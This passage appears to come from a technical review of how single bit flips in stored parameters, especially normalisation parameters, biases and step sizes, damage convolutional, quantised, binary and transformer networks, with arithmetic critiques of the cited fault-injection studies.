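In the basic MNIST network, the researchers found 11,019 harmful flips in 10,972 vulnerable parameters, so nearly every vulnerable parameter had exactly one dangerous bit, usually bit 30. The next three bits rarely mattered because they are 1 in almost any number between 0.00003 and 2, so flipping them only makes the number smaller.

All the harmful flips changed a 0 to a 1. Hong and colleagues explain that most parameters lie between −1 and 1, so a flip from 1 to 0 in the exponent can reduce a parameter's magnitude by at most 1. A flip from 0 to 1 can raise it to 10³⁶, a value that then dominates the calculation.

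Positive parameters were more often vulnerable than negative ones because, as in the U-Net, ReLU sets hugely negative values to zero. This is also why the share of vulnerable parameters is close to a half in so many networks. Replacing ReLU with PReLU, which lets negative values through, raised the share in the basic MNIST network from 50% to 99%. Replacing it with ReLU6, which caps values at 6, lowered the share to 1.4%. A cap stops huge numbers but not NaN, so very few of that network's vulnerable parameters can have caused damage by producing NaN. The network has no normalisation layers, and its weights cluster around zero, well away from the range where one flip produces NaN.

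The researchers compared upward and downward flips in five networks, none of which has batch normalisation. Their finding that only upward flips do harm therefore covers only weights and biases, and the way batch normalisation uses a stored variance in its arithmetic gives reason to doubt that the finding holds for variances.

Batch normalisation did little to protect the rest of the network, although the researchers expected it to help because it tends to keep parameter values small. In a CIFAR10 network trained with batch normalisation and dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training), 46.0% of parameters were vulnerable, compared with 46.8% in the plain version. On MNIST, the share rose slightly, from 50.2% to 51.0%. If a flip multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸, a weight of 0.01 is no safer than a weight of 0.1.

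Batch normalisation may even make the damage more severe. In the three ImageNet networks that use it (ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3), the share of vulnerable parameters hardly changed when the researchers raised the threshold from a 10% drop to an 80% drop, so a flip that caused at least a 10% drop usually caused at least an 80% drop. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that the normalisation layers in their U-Net widened the range of values passing through, which could produce this pattern. But the three networks are also much deeper than the other two, so depth could explain it equally well.

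### What a change of 0.02% means

The claim that normalisation parameters are resilient comes from an attempt to explain why InceptionV3 had a lower share of vulnerable parameters (40.8%) than the other ImageNet networks (42–49%). Most of the explanation was that InceptionV3 contains auxiliary classifiers, which are output branches used only during training. Excluding their parameters raised the share to 46.5%. Corrupting the running mean and running variance did negligible damage, and excluding the normalisation parameters raised the share of vulnerable parameters by 0.02%.

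No separate results are reported for γ or β, although the parameter counts for the MNIST networks show that both were in the pool. Adding batch normalisation to 30 channels increased the count from 21,840 to 21,962. The 122 extra numbers are four per channel plus two, and the last two are presumably the counters that PyTorch keeps for each normalisation layer.

The 0.02% is easy to misread, because normalisation parameters are such a small part of the network that excluding them could never have changed the total by much. Suppose they make up a fraction f of all parameters, and that the vulnerable share is vₙ among them and vₒ among the others. Then the overall share is

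v = f vₙ + (1 − f) vₒ

and excluding the normalisation parameters raises it by

vₒ − v = f (vₒ − vₙ)

InceptionV3's layer widths give 18,112 normalised channels with four numbers each, or 72,448 of the network's 27.2 million stored numbers, so f is 0.0027. Excluding these normalisation parameters would raise the overall share of vulnerable parameters by 0.11 percentage points if none of them were vulnerable, and lower it by 0.16 points if all of them were.

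The reported change lies between these limits. With v = 40.84% and a rise of 0.02 points, the formula gives a vₙ of about 33%, or about 40% if the researchers had already removed the auxiliary classifiers. Taken literally, the first figure implies that about a third of the normalisation parameters were vulnerable, which is too many to call these parameters resilient. This would happen if every γ and one in three β were vulnerable and all of the running statistics were harmless. Many other mixtures would also fit, so the 0.02-point rise doesn't show whether γ was sensitive or safe.

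Even the estimate of a third is unreliable. A random sample of 20,000 parameters from InceptionV3 contains only about 53 normalisation parameters, about 13 of them γ. If the researchers drew new samples after excluding the normalisation layers, chance alone would typically move the average of five samples by about 0.16 points, eight times the change they reported.

For ImageNet networks, the researchers flipped only bit 30, a shortcut that also misses some sensitive parameters. A γ of 2.5, for example, would probably have counted as safe, although flipping any one of bits 26 to 29 would multiply it by at least 256. The researchers acknowledge that this makes their estimates conservative.

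### Why a stored variance behaves differently from γ

The arithmetic gives better grounds for expecting running variances to tolerate flips of bit 30. Batch normalisation multiplies each centred input by γ and by a gain that depends on the stored variance:

gain = 1 / √(σ² + ε)

PyTorch sets ε to 10⁻⁵ by default. The table shows what happens to the gain when one bit of the variance flips.

| Stored variance | Flipped bit | New variance | Gain before | Gain after |
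|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 | 7.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 2.5 | 30 | 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 0.63 | 316 |
| 1.3 | 30 | NaN | 0.88 | NaN |
| 0.5 | 29 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.4 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 31 (the sign) | −0.5 | 1.4 | NaN |

Flipping bit 30 turns a value of 0.5 into an enormous number. If that value is γ, the channel's outputs become enormous too. If it is the variance, the layer divides by its square root, so the input's contribution vanishes and the channel outputs β at every position. The network loses the information in that channel, but later layers can often work without it.

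A variance of 2.5 instead falls to almost zero, leaving only ε under the square root, and the gain rises from 0.63 to 316, a factor of 500. The gain can't exceed 1/√ε unless the variance becomes negative, so a larger ε limits the damage more. MMPretrain, a library of image models, uses an ε of 0.001 in its version of InceptionV3, which reduces the factor for a variance of 2.5 from 500 to 50.

Even multiplying γ by 50 or 500 could do real harm. In the seventh normalisation layer of the pruned U-Net, flips that multiplied γ by a few hundred caused clearly more errors than the same flips did in other layers. But these factors are much smaller than the 2¹²⁸ by which a flip can multiply a γ below 1.

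A variance between 1 and 2 is no safer than γ, because flipping bit 30 turns it into NaN, and the whole channel then becomes NaN. The exception is a variance of exactly 1, which becomes infinity. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the channel outputs β. A γ of exactly 1 also becomes infinity, but the layer multiplies by γ, which is far worse.

A variance is most vulnerable to a flip in its sign bit. A sign flip leaves the magnitude of most parameters unchanged, but if a variance is larger than ε, the flip puts a negative number under the square root and the result is NaN. Software that replaced negative variances with zero would avoid the NaN, but the gain would then be 316 (1/√ε, with ε = 10⁻⁵).

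Division also reverses the rule that only upward flips do harm, because a drop in the variance amplifies a channel and a rise silences it. For a variance of 0.5, flipping bit 29 reduces it to almost zero and raises the gain by a factor of 224. Flipping bit 27 or 28 has nearly the same effect.

### Where the arithmetic and the reported result disagree

Hong and colleagues flipped only bit 30 in InceptionV3. For variances below 1, this is the only exponent-bit flip that silences a channel; the others amplify it or leave it nearly unchanged. If most of the network's running variances are below 1, the damage should therefore be negligible. The result does not carry over to the sign bit or the lower exponent bits, which they did not flip in that network. They flipped all 32 bits in the MNIST networks, two of which have batch normalisation, but reported only totals for those networks.

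Variances between 1 and 2 are harder to reconcile with the result, since each should turn a channel into NaN. InceptionV3 may have few of them, or the test may have missed them. If the remark rests on the five random samples, those contain only about 67 running variances in total.

It is harder to explain why the running mean looked harmless. The layer subtracts it from the input, so an error in it shifts the whole channel, much as an error in β does but in the opposite direction. Flipping bit 30 in a small positive mean makes the channel hugely negative, and flipping it in a small negative mean makes the channel hugely positive. In MMPretrain's version of InceptionV3, ReLU comes straight after normalisation, so a negative running mean should be about as dangerous as a positive β. The same flip turns a running mean with magnitude between 1 and 2 into NaN.

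Negligible damage from the running mean would make sense if the researchers tested very few running means, or if nearly all those they tested were positive and below 1. They give neither the values nor the number of flips. Flipping each bit of each running statistic in one ordinary classifier would settle the question, and it would take little compute because the layers are small.

Running statistics can also do harm when none of their own bits flip. If flips elsewhere change a layer's inputs, the stored mean and variance no longer match them. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) suggests this mismatch as a reason why some networks with batch normalisation tolerate bit errors poorly.

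### Sign flips in large weights

Hong and colleagues argued that a sign flip in an ordinary weight cannot do severe damage, because it changes a number between −1 and 1 by at most 2. Their MNIST results agreed with this, but they did not flip sign bits in any of the larger networks. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv flipped sign bits in 48 ImageNet classifiers (*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, 2025, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*).

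In many of the networks, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy, although Galil and colleagues identify 16 networks that lost at least half their accuracy at that level. Sign flips in large weights could do much more damage. One such flip removed 97% of the accuracy of the smallest MNASNet, a network designed for phones. In ConvNeXt-Base, one flip removed 0.7% of the accuracy and ten removed 28%.

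Part of the reason is that a sign flip changes a weight w by −2w, so its effect grows with the size of the weight. Training ends near a minimum of the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce), where the slope is close to zero and the curvature H determines how fast the loss rises. The usual approximation for a change of −2w is

increase in loss ≈ ½H(−2w)² = 2Hw²

Under the approximation, at equal curvature, flipping the sign of a weight ten times as large does a hundred times the damage. The approximation is meant for small changes, and flipping the sign of a large weight is a large change, so it is more reliable for ranking weights by importance than for predicting how much accuracy a network will lose.

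Galil and colleagues also compared sign flips with flips of the top exponent bit in 11 vision models. After ten flips, sign flips had done more damage in six models, exponent flips had done more in four, and the two were about equal in MobileNet-V2. The gaps were often large. EfficientNet-B0 lost 95.8% of its accuracy to sign flips and 37.4% to exponent flips, while ResNet-18 lost 70.6% to sign flips and 99.9% to exponent flips. Galil and colleagues conclude that sign flips typically do more damage per flip in vision models, but a six-to-four split is weak support for that. In the language models they tested, exponent flips could be more destructive.

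Sign flips can do more harm than exponent flips here, probably because the comparison concerns large weights. An exponent flip can multiply a smaller weight by 2¹²⁸, but it reduces any weight of 2 or more to nearly zero. It therefore changes a weight of 2.5 by about 2.5, whereas a sign flip changes it by 5. If EfficientNet-B0's largest weights are above 2, as its mild response to exponent flips suggests, sign flips should harm it more. ResNet-18 had the opposite response. Its average loss over one to ten exponent flips was 99.8%, so the first flip must have done nearly all the damage, as one would expect if it produced NaN or a huge number.

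Galil and colleagues do not report results for normalisation parameters separately, but the same arithmetic applies to γ. If γ is 2.5, flipping bit 30 removes the normalised signal from the channel, while flipping the sign reverses it, which is twice as large a change. If γ is below 2, as it is throughout the unpruned U-Net, flipping bit 30 is almost certainly worse than flipping the sign.

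## Quantised and binary networks that keep normalisation values in a wider format

A bit flip changes an 8-bit integer weight by at most 128 steps and cannot produce infinity or NaN. But most quantised networks still store a few numbers in 16 or 32 bits, usually including the normalisation parameters or the biases that have absorbed them. Flips in these numbers can do far more harm than flips in the weights.

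### Why a few numbers stay wide

When a convolution has 8-bit weights and inputs, the processor adds up their products in a 32-bit integer, because the sum would overflow a much narrower one. This sum is in units of S_w × S_x, the weight step size times the input step size. Software usually stores each bias as a 32-bit integer in the same units, so the processor can add it without conversion. Coarser biases would also cause a systematic error, because rounding a bias shifts every output of its channel by the same amount. There are so few biases that the extra bits add almost nothing to the model's size.

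Abumandour (2024), in *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, a thesis from Simon Fraser University, explains that batch normalisation involves a square root and a division, which are sensitive to rounding errors. Quantisation software therefore tends to keep batch normalisation parameters as 32-bit integers or in floating point, unless it folds them into an adjacent layer. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) report in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* that the official quantised files of the language models Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 also store the γ of RMSNorm in floating point. *MXFormer* (2026), a design for a transformer chip, holds all weights in a 4-bit format but computes layer normalisation in BF16.

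### The U-Net in 8 bits

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues repeated their fault injection on a quantised version of the driving network. The software folded the normalisation layers into the convolutions, so γ and β are no longer stored separately, and each bias includes β and the running mean. Weights are stored in 8 bits and biases in 32. Quantisation reduced the network from 118.77 to 29.70 MB and the overlap between its predictions and the true labels from 94.67% to 94.44%.

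Flips in the weights had little effect outside the first layer, whose errors reach the output directly through a skip connection. Flips in the biases caused nearly all the damage. Based on the layer widths, the network has about 7,000 biases, which occupy less than 0.1% of the stored bits.

The arithmetic explains most of this gap. For each output value, the processor computes

sum = Σ q_w(q_x − Z) + q_b

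where q_w, q_x and q_b are the stored integers for a weight, an input and the bias, and Z is the integer that represents an input of zero. A flip changes q_w by at most 128, and q_x − Z is at most 255, so a faulty weight can move the sum by at most 32,640. That is slightly less than 2¹⁵, the effect of flipping bit 15 of the bias, and it happens only where the input is at its maximum. Bias flips below bit 9 caused no errors and those below bit 13 very few, while bits 17 to 30 were the most harmful. Within that range, a higher bit made little further difference. The layer converts its result back to 8 bits, so once a flip has pushed a channel to the top of the range, a larger one cannot push it further.

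In a 32-bit integer, bit 31 counts as −2³¹ and every other bit k as +2^k. The biases in the layers that matter are mostly below about 2¹⁷ in magnitude, so their upper 14 or so bits only repeat the sign and are not needed. For example, one output-layer bias is 300, which is 100101100 in binary with 23 zeros in front. Another is −187, which is 01000101 with 24 ones in front.

Flipping one of the repeated zeros, at bit k, adds 2^k to a positive bias, so a flip in bit 20 turns 300 into 1,048,876. Flipping one of the repeated ones subtracts 2^k, which makes a negative bias far more negative, and ReLU then sets the channel to zero. The sign therefore matters here as it did in floating point, and in the first encoder layers the error rate increased with the share of positive biases. Flipping bit 31 instead makes small positive biases hugely negative and small negative ones hugely positive.

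Many biases in the base of the U-Net use 31 or 32 bits. The weights in the base are tiny, which makes S_w tiny, so representing a bias of ordinary size takes a very large number of quantisation steps. Bit flips in these biases, even in bit 31, did not change the output because the next layer multiplies the result by weights close to zero. In the 32-bit floating-point version, flips in the base caused errors only when a γ became NaN, which cannot happen with integers.

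The researchers also predicted error rates for the output layer. For flips in bits 17 to 30, they predicted 37.06% and measured 37.64%. For bit 31, they predicted 62.94% but measured 88% in the unpruned network and 93% in the pruned one. They attribute the gap to an uneven spread of flips over the six biases. But if they spread 1,550 flips evenly over 32 bit positions, about 48 hit bit 31, and chance would typically move the result by about 5 points, not 25 or 30. Overflow seems a likelier cause. A flip in bit 31 turns a small positive bias into a number just above the lowest that 32 bits can hold. If the rest of the sum is negative, the total can wrap round to a huge positive number, and the network then picks a class it should have rejected.

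In a further test, the researchers scattered up to 2,000 random flips over the whole network. The unpruned version tolerated them fairly well, as one would expect when fewer than two of those 2,000 flips land in a bias on average. They assume 20 flips per billion hours for each megabit, a rate based on manufacturers' figures for recent programmable chips. At that rate, this network would suffer one flip in about 24 years. (They give five flips an hour, which is a million times too high.)

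### Other networks with 32-bit biases

Abumandour found the same concentration in several small networks for phones and other devices. He flipped every stored bit in three of them, one at a time. Almost all flips were harmless, and the damaging ones clustered in a few short stretches of memory that held the 32-bit parameters. He then flipped random bits only within those stretches and counted how many flips it took to reduce accuracy to chance. The table shows the median over 500 runs, with shares calculated from the sizes in the thesis.

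| Network | Share of model size in 32-bit parameters | Median flips to reach guessing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 1.5% | 7 |
| DS-CNN | 4.1% | 10 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.6% | 14 |
| AutoEncoder | 2.4% | 16 |
| MobileNetV1 | 3.3% | 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4% | not reached |

Fifty bit flips scattered over a whole network usually had little effect, although DS-CNN, the smallest network, began to fail at about 40. In the language model GPT-2, 20 flips in the high-precision parameters, which make up 0.3% of the model, produced meaningless text in 32 of 50 trials, as judged by reading the output.

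In the 2026 follow-up by Abumandour and colleagues, one random flip in a high-precision group in ResNet18 lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while one in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero. Across six image and speech networks, a flip in a typical group of biases produced a squared change in the output scores 65 to 12,000 times as large as a flip in a typical group of weights did. ResNet-50 had been an exception in the thesis, but in most of the follow-up's runs its accuracy fell to chance level within 32 flips. Its earlier resilience may have depended on how that particular copy was trained or quantised.

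These biases are fragile partly because a 32-bit integer has more dangerous bits than a 32-bit floating-point number. Bit 30 causes most of the damage in floating point, whereas about 15 of the 32 bits in the U-Net's integer biases could ruin the output. Abumandour and colleagues give a related reason why language models needed more flips than the other networks. The language models' high-precision parameters are in floating point, where flips in the mantissa have little effect.

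Neither study isolates the effect of faults in γ, because normalisation had already been folded into the biases in many of these networks, and the language-model results combine normalisation parameters with attention biases. The results are evidence that storage format can make a small group of numbers sensitive to bit flips, whatever the group's role in the network.

### Binary networks

Binary networks, the most extreme form of quantisation, store most weights as single bits that stand for −1 or +1 and round the inputs to those weights to the same two values. A bit flip can therefore only change one of these values to the other. To preserve accuracy, however, many designs keep floating-point parameters in the first and last layers and in all operations between the convolutions, including batch normalisation and the activation functions.

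In *ZOBNN*, Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested two such image classifiers, FracBNN and DoReFa-Net. They gave every stored bit the same probability of flipping and averaged 500 runs. A floating-point counterpart of FracBNN began to lose accuracy at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, and at 10⁻⁴ its accuracy was no better than chance. FracBNN was almost unaffected at 10⁻⁵, but at 10⁻⁴ its accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 89.1% to 34%.

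The researchers also compared the layers of FracBNN and found that the binary convolutions lost the least accuracy. Batch normalisation, the activation functions and the last layer all began to fail at lower error rates, which suggests that floating-point storage is the common cause.

Floating-point parameters take up a substantial share of memory in these networks. Cutting them from 32 to 16 bits made FracBNN 13.4% smaller on CIFAR10 and 27.2% smaller on ImageNet. Since this halved the space they occupied, they must have filled about 27% and 54% of the memory beforehand. Binarising the other weights shrinks them 32-fold, which makes the parameters left in floating point a much larger target for bit flips by comparison.

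ZOBNN replaces the remaining floating-point parameters with b-bit integers that share one step size:

Δ = (largest parameter magnitude) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The largest parameter then just fits, and no bit flip can push any other parameter noticeably beyond it. Conventional quantisation would also need operations that convert values into integers and back, and faults could corrupt their stored step sizes. ZOBNN avoids these operations because scaling the results usually doesn't affect the next step's output. Multiplying a number by a positive Δ does not change its sign, which is all that the next binary layer uses, and multiplying all the final scores by Δ does not change which class has the highest score.

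With 16-bit integers, FracBNN kept 78% accuracy at an error rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 54% for the original network. At 10⁻⁴, FracBNN kept more than 58%, and DoReFa-Net kept more than 78%, compared with less than 48% for the original DoReFa-Net. FracBNN took 3.45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.46 for the floating-point network and 4.72 with conventional quantisation. Without faults, FracBNN's CIFAR10 accuracy was 88.9% at 16 bits and 87.1% at 8 bits.

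Reducing the bit width hurt accuracy more on ImageNet. It was 71.3% at 12 bits, close to the original 71.7%, but 66.5% at 10 bits and 0.1% at 8, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. This is probably because the single step size must be large enough to cover the network's largest parameter, so it rounds many small ones to zero. Integer storage also doesn't prevent division by zero, because ZOBNN's batch normalisation still divides by a stored standard deviation. If that integer is a power of two, such as 4, a single flip can make it zero.

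### Batch normalisation as one threshold

Some binary networks can do without separate normalisation parameters. If the network uses only the sign of the normalised value, it only needs to know whether

γ(x − μ)/s + β ≥ 0, with s = √(σ² + ε)

For a positive γ, this is the same as asking whether x ≥ τ, where

τ = μ − βs/γ

A negative γ reverses the comparison. One threshold τ therefore replaces γ, β and both running statistics.

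The threshold can also be a small integer. In a binary convolution, x is a sum of n products that are each −1 or +1, so the processor can count the +1 products and compare that count with the threshold. With a 3 × 3 filter and 256 input channels, n is 2,304, and the threshold fits in 12 bits.

Suppose μ = 10, s = 40, γ = 1.2 and β = 0.3. Then τ is 0, and the channel outputs +1 when at least 1,152 of the 2,304 products are +1. If x is roughly normally distributed, that happens about 61% of the time. The table shows the effect of a bit flip in the threshold.

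| Flipped bit | New threshold | Outputs that are +1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,152 | 61% |
| 0 | 1,153 | 59% |
| 3 | 1,160 | 45% |
| 5 | 1,184 | 9% |
| 10 | 128 | 100% |
| 11 | 3,200 | 0% |

At worst, the channel gets stuck at +1 or −1. In a following convolution of the same size, it supplies 9 of the 2,304 products, so the fault can change the sum by at most 18, less than half the ordinary spread of 40 in this example. If the network also stores a bit for the direction of the comparison, flipping it would invert the whole channel, but would still change the next sum by at most 18.

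Even a threshold stored in floating point would be fairly safe. A comparison with NaN is false, so a NaN threshold would fix the channel's output at one value instead of spreading NaN through the network the way γ did in the U-Net.

This follows from arithmetic, and Ghavami and colleagues did not test it. It also applies only where the network uses just the sign. FracBNN is based on ResNet, which adds a block's output to its input, and that addition uses the actual values.

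### How normalisation affects the step size

Quantised networks depend on another small group of numbers, the step sizes. Many papers call them scales or scaling factors, but they are not the same as γ. A larger step size increases the error caused by every bit flip in the integers, and batch normalisation helps keep step sizes small.

*Mind the Scaling Factors* (Fasfous, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2022) compared 8-bit versions of ResNet20 with and without batch normalisation. Without it, the values inside the network spread much more widely, and one layer needed a step size 211 times as large. The researchers used a programmable chip to flip bits in the weights and inputs as they entered the multipliers, testing 90 combinations of bit position, frequency and other settings. On average, faults changed 60% of predictions in the network without normalisation and 29% in the one with it. Normalisation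 may not explain the whole difference, because the network without it was also less accurate when there were no faults (79.12% against 92.03%), and less confident predictions may change more easily.

Networks trained to resist deliberately altered images had step sizes up to seven times as large as normal, and the failure rate of ResNet20 rose to 47%. Training with a stronger penalty on large weights brought the convolutions' step sizes back to normal, but the failure rate fell only to 40%, so those step sizes cannot explain the whole increase. Fasfous and colleagues suggest that the rate stayed high because the penalty did not directly restrain γ and β.

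### When the step size itself flips

Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues did not flip bits in the step sizes, partly because their U-Net has so few of them. Newer formats have far more step sizes because each small block of values has its own.

| Format | Values per block | Block's step size | Share of stored bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 32 integers of 8 bits | FP16 | 5.9% |
| MXFP4 | 32 values of 4 bits | 8-bit power of two | 5.9% |
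| NVFP4 | 16 values of 4 bits | 8-bit E4M3 | 11.1% |

According to *CertiSum* (2026), language-model software uses Q8_0, and current NVIDIA and AMD graphics processors support MXFP4 directly. In all three formats, step sizes take up much more memory than normalisation parameters, so random flips hit step sizes far more often.

In MXFP4, the step size is stored as an exponent alone, encoded like the exponent field of FP32. If the step size is 2⁻⁶, flipping the top bit raises it to 2¹²² and multiplies all 32 values in the block by 2¹²⁸. If it is 1, the same flip produces the NaN pattern, and *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023) specifies that every value in the block is then NaN.

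NVFP4 limits the damage. *Four Over Six* (2025) gives the usual way to choose its step sizes. The 4-bit values go up to 6 and the block step sizes up to 448, and a third number, α, rescales the whole tensor (the array of values that the layer stores together):

α = (largest magnitude in the tensor) / (6 × 448)

A faulty block step size can therefore produce at most 6 × 448 × α, the largest magnitude the tensor already contained, unless the fault turns the step size into NaN. This can happen in the block with the tensor's largest value, which has a step size of 448. Its exponent bits are 1111 and its mantissa bits are 110. Flipping the last mantissa bit gives 1111 and 111, the pattern for NaN, so the least significant bit of this step size is the most dangerous one. α is in FP32 and has no such limit, and flipping its top exponent bit would normally multiply the whole tensor by 2¹²⁸.

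Step sizes may explain an odd result in the 2026 study by Abumandour and colleagues, who flipped 64 random bits in each of four Q8_0 language models and saw accuracy fall to chance in up to 12.5% of runs. The quantised tensors hold over 99.96% of the bits, so at most about 2.5% of runs can have hit a normalisation parameter or anything else outside them. The other failures must have started inside the quantised tensors. Each Q8_0 block has 272 bits, including the top exponent bit of its step size, so 64 flips have a 21% chance of hitting at least one such exponent bit. The study did not separate flips in step sizes from flips in integers, so this explanation remains an inference.

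Bit flips in the integer weights can also cause severe failures. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 runs with random flips in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly 200,000 flips per run. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most runs, but it rose above 100 in 26 runs and reached 6,442 in the worst. The researchers found that a single flipped weight bit could be enough to reproduce such a failure.

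## LayerNorm and RMSNorm in transformers

Quantised language models usually keep the scale parameters (γ) of their normalisation layers in floating point, so a bit flip can still turn a γ into an enormous number or NaN. The effect of the faulty value depends on the structure of the transformer, the architecture used in almost all language models and many image models.

A transformer holds a vector of d features (4,096 in Llama-2-7B) for each token or, in an image model, each small patch of the image. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention sublayer, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP sublayer, which processes each token separately. A residual connection adds each sublayer's output to the vector, so the vector accumulates the outputs of all the sublayers and is called the residual stream. In most current models, a normalisation layer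 rescales a copy of the residual stream before each sublayer, and one more normalisation layer follows the last block.

### From one γ to every feature

If x̂ⱼ is feature j after normalisation, the layer passes on γⱼx̂ⱼ, and the matrix W that follows computes

output k = Σⱼ γⱼx̂ⱼWⱼₖ

A fault in γᵢ changes feature i of every token. The next matrix multiplication computes each output feature as a weighted sum that includes γᵢx̂ᵢ, so the fault spreads to all the features of all the tokens. The sublayer's output is then added to the residual stream, which every later block receives.

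The damage depends on the value of γ and on the number format. Take the MLP of a Llama-style model. Two matrices each compute a set of hidden values from the normalised vector. The model applies a function called SiLU to one set, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. It then multiplies the two sets together, and a third matrix, the down-projection, converts the products back to d features. The table shows what happens when the top exponent bit of one γ before this MLP flips. (The FP16 estimate for 0.05 assumes 11,000 hidden values and weights of about 0.02.)

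| γ before | Format | γ after | What the MLP adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | FP16 or BF16 | NaN | NaN in every feature |
| 0.05 | BF16 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | NaN in every feature |
| 0.05 | FP16 | 3,276 | values in the thousands |
| 2.5 | FP16 or BF16 | almost 0 | nearly the usual output |

In the BF16 case with a γ of 0.05, both sets of hidden values contain numbers around 10³⁵. Their products exceed the format's maximum of 3.4 × 10³⁸ and become infinite, and the down-projection then adds positive and negative infinities, which gives NaN. Attention also produces NaN, because it multiplies query vectors by key vectors and the faulty γ has inflated both. In the U-Net, a γ below 1 became a huge finite number that often had to grow further before it overflowed. In a Llama-style model in BF16 or FP32, overflow is almost immediate, so a γ below 1 is hardly safer than one between 1 and 2.

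In FP16 the flip multiplies γ by only 65,536, and the result can stay finite. The faulty feature then dominates the MLP's hidden values, which become the same for every token apart from a factor of x̂ᵢ. SiLU removes its negative inputs, and which inputs are negative depends only on the sign of x̂ᵢ. The MLP therefore pushes nearly every token in one of two fixed directions by thousands of units, while ordinary features are usually far smaller. The residual stream retains little of the original text beyond one bit per token. These effects are calculated rather than measured, but they show why a finite error in γ can be almost as bad as NaN.

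### What the next normalisation layer does

The next normalisation layer limits the size of a finite error, at the expense of the other features. Suppose that one feature has the value A and the other d − 1 features have a root mean square of r. RMSNorm divides the whole vector by

√((A² + (d − 1)r²) / d)

When |A| is much larger than r√d, the RMS is close to |A|/√d. After normalisation, the faulty feature is about √d (or −√d if A is negative), and every other feature xⱼ is about xⱼ√d/|A|, which tends to zero as |A| grows. For d = 4,096, the faulty feature's magnitude is limited to 64. The table uses this d and r = 1, and omits the multiplication by γ that follows.

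| A | Faulty feature after RMSNorm | Other features multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 45.3 | 0.71 |
| 640 | 63.7 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 64.0 | 0.006 |

Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean before rescaling, but this makes almost no difference. For d = 4096, the faulty feature tends to √(d − 1) ≈ 63.99, and the others tend to −1/√(d − 1) ≈ −0.016 instead of zero.

This result counts against an explanation in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, which found GPT-2 slightly more resilient than Qwen3-1.7B, a model more than ten times its size. The paper attributes the difference to GPT-2's LayerNorm, arguing that subtracting the mean suppresses large deviations, while Qwen3's RMSNorm lets them persist. But the two kinds of layer behave almost identically when an error affects a single feature. Subtracting the mean would help only if an error shifted many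 features in the same direction. The models also differ in many other ways, including the design of their MLPs, and nobody tested the explanation by swapping the normalisation layers.

Batch normalisation behaves differently because its statistics are constants at inference. With a stored standard deviation of 1, it would pass on an error of 640 at full size without affecting the other channels. RMSNorm reduces the error to 63.7 but also shrinks every other feature tenfold. In both cases the faulty feature is still 640 times as large as a typical one. RMSNorm and LayerNorm therefore prevent the layer-by-layer error growth seen in the U-Net, but they do not recover the signal that the error has masked.

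The limit of √d also assumes that the layer can calculate A². In FP32, squaring anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ gives infinity, and dividing by infinity turns every feature of the token into zero. RMSNorm then outputs zeros, and LayerNorm outputs β. GPT-2's MLP does not multiply two sets of hidden values together, so a γ of 0.05 corrupted by the bit flip just before the MLP would produce numbers around 10³⁵ rather than NaN. Every later normalisation layer, including the final one before the model predicts a word, would then output its β for almost every token. The model would make the same prediction at nearly every position, whatever the text.

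In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in the 32-bit integer results of matrix multiplications in two language models, OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, and LLaMA-2-7B, which uses RMSNorm. They assumed that stored numbers were correct. In each block, the matrix that produces attention's output and the last matrix in the MLP were much more sensitive than the rest. A normalisation layer follows both, after the residual addition. In one example, a single error raised the standard deviation of the features from 2.83 to 6.30, so normalisation would shrink the other features to about 45% of their normal size.

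The study also compared a few large errors with many small ones that added up to the same total. The sensitive matrices withstood the small errors but not the large ones, while the other matrices withstood both. The formula predicts this because the layer squares each value. One error of 1,000 adds a million to the sum of squares, but a thousand errors of 1 add only about a thousand.

Normalisation may be only part of the reason these matrices are sensitive. The software keeps their results in floating point but rounds some other results back to 8 bits, which caps large errors. Xie and colleagues saw this capping when they compared the matrix that computes the attention keys with the one that produces the attention output. The sensitive matrices also add their results directly to the residual stream, so an error reaches every later block without passing through another matrix first.

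### Normalising before or after a sublayer

If F stands for a sublayer, the two common arrangements are

normalise before: x ← x + F(Norm(x))

normalise after: x ← Norm(x + F(x))

The original 2017 transformer normalised after each sublayer. GPT-2 and Llama normalise before each sublayer, and *Fine-Grained Fault Sensitivity Analysis of Vision Transformers Under Soft Errors* (2025) notes that vision transformers do too.

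When normalisation comes before the sublayer, a faulty γ affects only the copy of the vector that enters that sublayer. If a flip takes γ from 2.5 to nearly zero, the sublayer loses one of its d input features, but the rest of the model still has that feature. An upward flip does lasting damage because it makes the sublayer add a huge vector to the residual stream. Later normalisation layers rescale only copies of the stream, so they don't shrink the vector within it. Later sublayers therefore receive inputs of ordinary size, and their outputs are far too small to cancel the vector.

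When normalisation comes after the sublayer, γ multiplies the residual stream itself. A bit flip that reduces one element of γ to nearly zero erases the corresponding feature for all later layers, unless a later sublayer adds something to it. A flip that makes the element very large can produce a huge finite value, which lasts only until the next normalisation layer rescales the whole stream. However, the faulty feature and whatever the next sublayer computed from it still take up nearly all of the rescaled vector, so most of the information is lost whether normalisation comes before or after the sublayer.

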